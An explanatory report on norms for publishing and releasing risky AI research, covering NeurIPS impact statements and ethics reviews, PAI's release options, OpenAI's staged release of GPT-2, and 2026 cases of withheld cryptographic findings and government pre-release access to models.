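NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors now had to complete a checklist, which included a question about whether they had discussed potential negative societal impacts. They could answer "no" without risking rejection for it. They could discuss impacts anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted toward the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. The chairs also planned to tell reviewers to reward authors for being frank about possible harms.

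Far fewer authors discussed consequences once they had the choice. In 2020, 90% of papers accepted at NeurIPS attempted a statement. Liu and colleagues found one in only 768 papers from 2021, or 33%. They searched for phrases such as "societal impact", so they could have missed discussions worded differently, but they read a dozen of the papers without a match and found no discussion of consequences. The method is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The drop is a problem for the suggestion, in the 2022 follow-up to PAI's project, that venues could begin with voluntary reviews.

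Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of the 2021 statements. Although NeurIPS had asked about negative impacts, 36% discussed positive ones. About 14% mentioned malicious users, such as people who make deepfakes. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and five papers (2%) had put one into practice. Authors often passed the responsibility to practitioners, to future research or to their field as a whole. In one paper on clustering, a way of sorting data into groups, the researchers wrote that such methods had known problems with fairness and privacy but that they did not expect their work to add new ones.

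That answer would probably have satisfied PAI's rule of thumb, which allowed researchers making small advances to cite someone else's fuller discussion. In 14 of the 96 ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues read, the reviewer likewise described a problem as belonging to a wider field. Some of these reviewers still asked the authors to say more, while others treated it as a reason not to reject the paper. One accepted that an image generator could be misused but thought the concern was not unique to that kind of model. The "slow drip problem" could arise in peer review this way, with each paper passing because the field was already risky.

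### Which papers reached the ethics reviewers

NeurIPS expanded its ethics reviews while it relaxed the rules on statements. The chairs described the next two years in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) and *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022).

| Year and track | Ethics reviewers | Papers | Outcome |
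|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 22 | 13 reviewed, all with strong technical reviews | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021, main track | 105 | 265 flagged out of 9,122 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions that all eventually met |
| 2022, main track | 128 | 419 flagged | At least 103 had no apparent ethical issue; rejections not reported |
| 2022, datasets and benchmarks | Not reported separately | 81 flagged | 31 had confirmed issues, 4 of them severe |

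In 2020 the ethics reviewers saw only papers that were otherwise likely to be accepted, but from 2021 they were meant to see every flagged paper, because the chairs wanted all authors to get advice. The jump after 2020 therefore does not mean that research had become more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues called the reviews "educational, not prohibitive". Ethics reviewers could not reject papers themselves. In the four severe cases of 2022, the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance and left the decision to the track's chairs.

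PAI's proposed panel would depend on someone spotting the risky papers. In 2021, NeurIPS incidentally tested this when it sent 882 papers to two independent committees to see how consistent its decisions were. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That overlap is still greater than chance would predict, since random flagging would have produced an expected overlap of less than one paper.

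Late in the process, the chairs also searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers should have flagged but had not, including work on surveillance and on generating faces and voices. Face swapping, the example from PAI's white paper, is close to the missed research. The chairs searched for keywords again in 2022. This is an easy partial remedy, but it finds only topics that somebody already considers risky.

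Reviewers also flagged many papers that had no ethical problem, sometimes because they disliked how the results were presented. In 2022 they flagged more than 112 main-track papers without giving any reason. Even specialist ethics reviewers often disagreed. The 2021 figures imply that when two of them read the same paper, both found a problem in about 39% of cases, neither did in 35%, and only one did in 26%. PAI had suggested agreed risk levels for AI research, but nobody had written them. Bengio and colleagues concluded that reviewers needed better guidance on what counts as an ethical issue.

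The reviews also covered much more than downstream consequences. In 2021, reviewers flagged 52 papers for inappropriate applications or impact, 51 for privacy and security, and 47 for research integrity problems such as plagiarism. PAI had tried to keep these subjects apart. But some of the problems were close to its concerns. Several papers described attacks on AI systems already in public use, and their authors had not properly warned the operators, which goes against coordinated disclosure. Ethics reviewers sometimes recommended restricting the distribution of data or code, one of the options PAI had in mind for its panel.

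Liu and colleagues found that 67% of the 96 ethics reviews they studied recommended adding material, while 6% recommended removing some. About half asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and 27% asked for steps to reduce it. Authors who replied always accepted at least some of the advice, but the conference checked that they had followed it only when acceptance was conditional. The sample consists mostly of accepted papers, because the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers remained private, so it provides little evidence about whether a bad ethics review hurt a paper's chances. Flagged papers had a lower acceptance rate in 2021, 16% against about 26% overall, but some reviewers flagged papers they thought were weak, so the flag may not have been the cause.

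### Review before the research begins

The chairs of NAACL, a conference on language processing, reported in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) that they had accepted six papers after imposing ethical conditions and rejected one. They considered the process highly valuable but very difficult to carry out well. They said a programme committee was not the best group to ensure that work meets ethical standards, and wanted as much of the review as possible to happen before authors submit. PAI had likewise asked research leaders to review projects early.

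At Stanford University, researchers must satisfy a panel called the Ethics and Society Review before they can receive a grant from one of the university's main AI funding programmes (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). Applicants identify the risks their project poses to society and explain how its design will reduce them, and the panel works with them on the answers.

In surveys and interviews, 58% of researchers who had dealt with the panel felt that it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects to it. They also wanted more help with reasoning about ethical and social issues. The 58% figure is the best sign from any of these schemes that a review can change research as well as the text of a paper. But it reflects the researchers' own impressions, and there was no comparison group of unreviewed projects. It also does not show that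 the changes made anything safer. The researchers' willingness to return is weaker evidence, because they needed the panel's approval to get the grant.

Stanford's scheme also depends on a funder that can set conditions. A company that pays for its own research can skip such a review, and PAI had left funders out of its recommendations. According to Luccioni and colleagues, Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford all said the NeurIPS ethics review helped prompt their own internal reviews. Conferences may therefore have indirectly influenced early review to some extent, even at companies.

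### What PAI's work changed

The white paper's clearest documented effect was at the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which cited it in a 2021 editorial (volume 3, page 367) announcing a new requirement for ethical statements. According to Srikumar and colleagues, the policy applies to papers that involve identifying or detecting people or groups of people, including work with behavioural and socio-economic data. It is narrower than PAI's recommendation, which covered every paper. Liesbeth Venema of the journal was one of the white paper's main contributors, so the journal may also have influenced the white paper.

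PAI influenced NeurIPS mainly through people. Rosie Campbell, who led PAI's project, was one of five organisers of the NeurIPS workshop *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (2020). The 2021 chairs said they considered the views expressed there, a survey of authors and the experience of other conferences when they designed the checklist. Iason Gabriel chaired the first ethics reviews, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji helped to chair those of 2021 and 2022. Both had given PAI feedback on the white paper. This shows that PAI and NeurIPS drew on some of the same experts, but not that NeurIPS was following PAI's advice, since the checklist predated the white paper.

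In 2022, PAI continued its work with conferences by holding a meeting for their organisers with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British one that studies data and AI. That December, Srikumar and colleagues published their follow-up comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Without counting venues, they judged that uptake of ethics review was low and that most conferences and journals had not started. They were especially concerned that leading computer vision conferences, whose research is close to applications such as surveillance, had no such process. However, Bengio and colleagues had listed CVPR, a large computer vision conference, among those taking steps on ethics. The two groups may have defined a review differently.

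The comment proposed more research on what the reviews achieve, more experiments with different kinds of review, and regular meetings where organisers could compare results. Srikumar and colleagues noted that all existing studies of researchers' responses concerned NeurIPS 2020. By then, other venues had chosen lighter requirements. ICLR, another machine learning conference, made authors acknowledge a code of ethics but did not usually expect them to discuss ethics in the paper. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several natural language processing conferences, used a checklist.

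NeurIPS kept its ethics reviews, and *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (Chen, Mackey and Poland, 2023) reports that 396 people volunteered as reviewers that year. Under NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*, the main aim was to give authors critical feedback. Area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, could reject a submission that had "grossly violated" the conference's ethical principles if ethics reviewers recommended it. Authors were still attaching completed copies of the checklist to their papers in 2026.

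## Choosing how to release risky work

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS sometimes advised authors to restrict the distribution of their code or data. The Partnership on AI (PAI) had drafted more detailed advice for such cases on its project page, splitting the decision into four choices: when to release the work, to whom, which parts, and on what terms. PAI expected researchers to combine these in most cases, but did not expect any combination to prevent misuse permanently. It aimed to make risky work harder to obtain or copy, so that fewer people would have both the means and the motive to misuse it, and to gain time to prepare.

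### The four choices

PAI listed five options for timing:

- **Delayed release:** the authors wait until they are satisfied with the safeguards.
- **Staged release:** they release weaker versions first and watch how people use them.
- **Evented release:** they wait for something to happen, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work.
- **Timed release:** they announce a publication date in advance, which gives everyone a fixed period to prepare.
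- **Periodic evaluation:** they announce a date on which they will reconsider releasing more.

Only a timed release commits the authors to publishing. Under the other options, a lab could keep its work secret indefinitely without breaking a promise.

The second choice is who gets to see the work. Researchers could share it with trusted collaborators, particular academics or experts who might build defences, or they could let people apply for access. PAI also suggested briefing trusted journalists, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, to encourage responsible reporting.

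The third choice is which parts of the work to release, and PAI considered each part separately. A paper can describe a finding in more or less detail, though sometimes even announcing a new capability could be dangerous. Researchers can publish a small sample of their data, enough for others to evaluate the results, and a smaller or altered version of the model. Code that trains a model on one graphics chip is less open to misuse than code that runs easily on hundreds. Researchers can instead keep everything on their own computers and let people use the model through an interface, where they can limit the number of requests. An interface is also easier to withdraw than model weights, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them.

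The last choice is the terms of use. A licence or contract could forbid recipients to pass the work on, restrict them to stated purposes, or require them to consult the authors before using it for anything else. PAI admitted these terms might not deter people willing to break the rules, but thought they could limit the spread of unintended uses.

The choices can undermine each other if a lab considers them separately. In one of PAI's hypothetical scenarios, an organisation analyses the risks thoroughly and publishes only the parts it thinks are safe, but a student uses them to reconstruct the whole system.

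### Questions about threats, and credit for waiting

PAI drafted questions for researchers to consider before publication. Some involve imagining a scenario. In one, a research assistant walks up to the researcher's desk with a look of dread two weeks after the paper comes out, and the researcher has to say what happened. Another question is why the researcher might, in a year's time, regret publishing or regret not publishing. It is important to include the regret of not publishing, because considering only harm tends to favour secrecy.

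PAI's questions for modelling threats cover who would want to misuse the work and whether they have the computing power, money, skill and data to do it. Others are about how likely another group is to make the same discovery, and how soon, and about how someone could modify the system and how much computing each modification would take. PAI distinguished between training a model from scratch on different data, fine-tuning the existing one (training it a little further on new data), using the researchers' data to train a more powerful model, and combining the system with another.

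The answers can show which part to hold back. If the easiest attack is to fine-tune the finished model, withholding the training data achieves little, and the lab would do better to offer the model only through an interface. If attackers lack good data, publishing only a sample may be enough. But PAI admitted that it still needed a list of the kinds of harm AI research can cause, and a map of possible attackers by skill, computing resources and time. Without these, researchers have to guess which release strategy would stop which attackers.

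Researchers who delay publication can also lose credit for a discovery if someone else publishes first. PAI suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text, and changing even one letter produces a different string. Researchers publish the string first and the paper later, and anyone can then repeat the calculation to confirm that the text existed on the earlier date. A hash has no key, although PAI wrote of releasing one, so researchers only need to publish the unaltered paper to complete the proof.

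A hash proves that the authors had written the paper, but not that the paper was good. PAI therefore sketched a procedure that involves a conference or journal. The authors tell reviewers that they may want to delay publication and ask for the reviewers' opinion. If the venue accepts the paper, the authors ask it to hold publication until a specific date, and can withdraw the paper if the venue refuses. They then record the paper in a log of delayed publications, which they can show to future employers. This would help early-career researchers most, but it works only if venues agree to hold papers and employers value work they cannot read.

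### How OpenAI released GPT-2

OpenAI made all four choices when it released GPT-2, the first of them before PAI's project existed. It released the model in four stages over nine months.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version, in parameters | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from larger versions and a basic detector for GPT-2's text |
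| August | 774 million | A model-sharing agreement for other organisations to copy, and a report on its experience |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code and an improved detector |

The schedule also involved some periodic evaluation. In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or findings from OpenAI's partners, could change that plan.

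Four research partners had access to the full GPT-2 model before the public did. Cornell University studied how convincing people found its text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the model's text after fine-tuning. The agreement was non-commercial, and according to Solaiman and colleagues, partners had to submit manuscripts to OpenAI for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. The review gave OpenAI time to spot dangerous details, but also an early look at outside research on its own product.

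The partners' results influenced OpenAI's final decision. Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small gain from the last step made it more inclined to release the full model. This reasoning has the same weakness as PAI's rule of thumb about small advances. Each stage looks minor next to the one before, but the total increase from the 355-million version to the full model was more than four times the size of the last step.

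Other results were less reassuring. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could produce propaganda for them. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful. The one it released in November caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI ended the delay without a good enough detector. It expected detection to remain difficult for a long time, so waiting could have meant never releasing the model.

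### Did the delay prevent any harm?

In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had not seen anyone do so. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Well-resourced attackers, such as groups working for governments, were the hardest to observe and the most able to build their own model.

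By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Conor Leahy, who worked independently, also built a copy of GPT-2 and, according to CSET, said on Twitter that he planned to make it public. Other developers released larger language models between August and November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway because it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. By then, the delay was more useful for testing that procedure than for preventing others from getting the capability.

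The lack of visible misuse has several possible explanations. The delay may have worked, GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, as many researchers had said in February, or attackers may have used it without anyone noticing. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2019 if OpenAI had released everything at once. OpenAI also made its report on the day it released the full model, so the evidence from public use covered only the weaker versions. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as the text became more coherent, so the lack of visible misuse of a weak model is poor evidence that people won't misuse a strong one.

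GPT-2 provides better evidence that labs can coordinate. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release the large version, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of their own text generator, GROVER. OpenAI said both teams had explicitly adopted a staged approach similar to its own. As of August, nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, although several groups could have. Quick replication by others, the most common objection to withholding research, defeats a delay only if those who replicate the work also publish or misuse it.

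### Objections that PAI only partly answered

PAI accepted that others might replicate withheld work, but argued that a delay still reduces the number of people who can misuse it in the meantime. The delay for GPT-2 lasted only months, and a delay that short is worthwhile only if someone uses it to prepare.

A second objection is that sharing work with trusted people creates gatekeepers. PAI had no real solution to this and warned that review processes could also concentrate power and disadvantage small organisations. OpenAI's experience suggests that finding the right people is hard too. It had struggled to work out whom to contact at other labs about unreleased models, and these conversations required both sides to talk candidly about proprietary systems.

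Withholding parts of the work also makes results harder to reproduce. PAI conceded that this was a loss, since scientists need many of the same details to check a system that an attacker would need to copy it. Giving academics limited access reduces the problem, as does releasing a small dataset for evaluation. But researchers who need the developer's permission cannot fully replace independent critics.

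Finally, a company can use safety as a pretext for protecting its intellectual property. PAI wanted coordination to prevent this, among other problems, but pointed out that there are also incentives to release work, because researchers need publications and companies can gain market power by giving software away. PAI wanted outside experts to advise researchers under strict non-disclosure agreements. These could reassure companies, but the public would have to trust experts who could not explain their advice. A timed release seems a better test of a company's sincerity, because anyone can see whether it keeps to the date.

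### What later release schemes owe to PAI

PAI's list of options resembles how OpenAI released GPT-2, partly because OpenAI helped with the project. In November 2019, OpenAI said it was continuing its work on publication norms by taking part in PAI's project.

The most direct claim that the project influenced companies comes from Solaiman and colleagues, who wrote that Salesforce and the companies behind the Deepfake Detection Challenge were trying out processes based on it. Salesforce published its model at the end of its trial, so following such a process did not necessarily mean withholding anything.

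In October 2023, the Partnership on AI issued guidance on deploying foundation models, which are large general-purpose models adaptable to many tasks. Its recommendations vary with the type of model and release. Maginative's *Partnership on AI Releases Initial Guidance for Safe AI Model Deployment* reported 22 possible guidelines, open for public comment until 15 January 2024. PAI followed this in 2024 with work on the risks of models whose weights anyone can download. Both efforts deal with product releases, which the white paper had left aside, and both treat the form of release as a factor in risk. But PAI presented the 2023 guidance as a complement to companies' own approaches, at a time of White House commitments and preparations for the first AI safety summit. The resemblance and the shared organisation suggest a connection with the publication project but don't establish one.

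The same is true of later work by Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report. In 2023 Solaiman described a gradient of release from fully closed to fully open systems. A 2025 paper with several co-authors examined access in practice, including whether people have the computing resources and skills to use what a developer releases. PAI had also called openness a spectrum, but Solaiman had studied these questions at OpenAI since GPT-2, which would explain the similarity even if PAI had never drawn up its list. Solaiman's authorship is evidence that the later work continued OpenAI's, but only indirect evidence that it continued PAI's.

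### Withholding a discovery in 2026

By 2026, AI companies were making the same kinds of choices about far more capable systems. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would soon release its Astra model broadly but initially limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. Everyone outside the GPT-2 partnerships had received the same weaker model, but OpenAI planned to give different people access to different capabilities of Astra.

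The clearest recent case of withheld research concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private online. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

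This is much closer to coordinated disclosure than GPT-2 was, because organisations that use vulnerable cryptography can switch to the newer standards, whereas no company could patch the human tendency to believe fluent text. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. Defenders can act on the warning without knowing the method. Still, PAI had cautioned that announcing a capability can be dangerous, and rivals learn from this announcement that there is a method to find.

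Anthropic had published similar research when it affected no system in production. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum scheme for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The difference suggests a sensible rule of publishing findings of scientific interest but withholding the method when it threatens systems already in use.

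The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that responsible disclosure is essential when a discovery could threaten deployed systems, particularly if people need time to assess it and respond. But she distinguished this from slowing discovery, and defended continued research. She argued that cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades openly attacking it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

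Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in support of continuing their research, but her argument also counts against their secrecy. If others will soon make the same discoveries, withholding the methods helps only for a limited time, and the companies set no date for publishing them. Goldwasser wanted labs to coordinate with the cryptographic research community as well as with security agencies, whereas the companies mentioned consulting only the government. They also did not give the discovery dates, so outsiders cannot judge how promptly they reported the weaknesses. PAI's proposed hash would suit this case well because it would let the companies prove later what they had known and when, without revealing anything now.

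### The government as gatekeeper

The white paper left policymakers to later work, but the Partnership on AI (PAI) also looked at how governments control dangerous information. On its project page, PAI described the US policy that nuclear weapons information is "born secret", or classified by default, and noted doubts about whether such a blanket restriction is constitutional. PAI preferred a more nuanced approach, developed with the research community.

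An executive order issued by President Trump in June 2026 gave the US government a role in deciding when companies release their most capable models. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order set up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. National security agencies use classified tests to decide which models qualify. The government may also give early access to "trusted partners" it chooses.

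A clause in the order rules out mandatory licensing, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner made the same argument earlier in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. In Conner's view, no company could treat such a request as optional after what happened to Anthropic.

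The inference is reasonable, although it is based on one forced withdrawal and one company's compliance. The Center for American Progress is an advocacy group and a strong critic of the administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects to unchecked power, since a president could secretly favour one company over another or give a political ally early access.

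PAI had worried about gatekeepers among researchers and companies, and under the AI testing framework even the rules are secret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the framework but the public would not see it. Much of the industry, it reported, did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

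The government's reach also has limits. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that companies submit closed models voluntarily and that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models once a developer has released them. It does not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which publish advanced open models. A US company that delays a release therefore still risks a competitor taking advantage of the delay, as PAI had warned.
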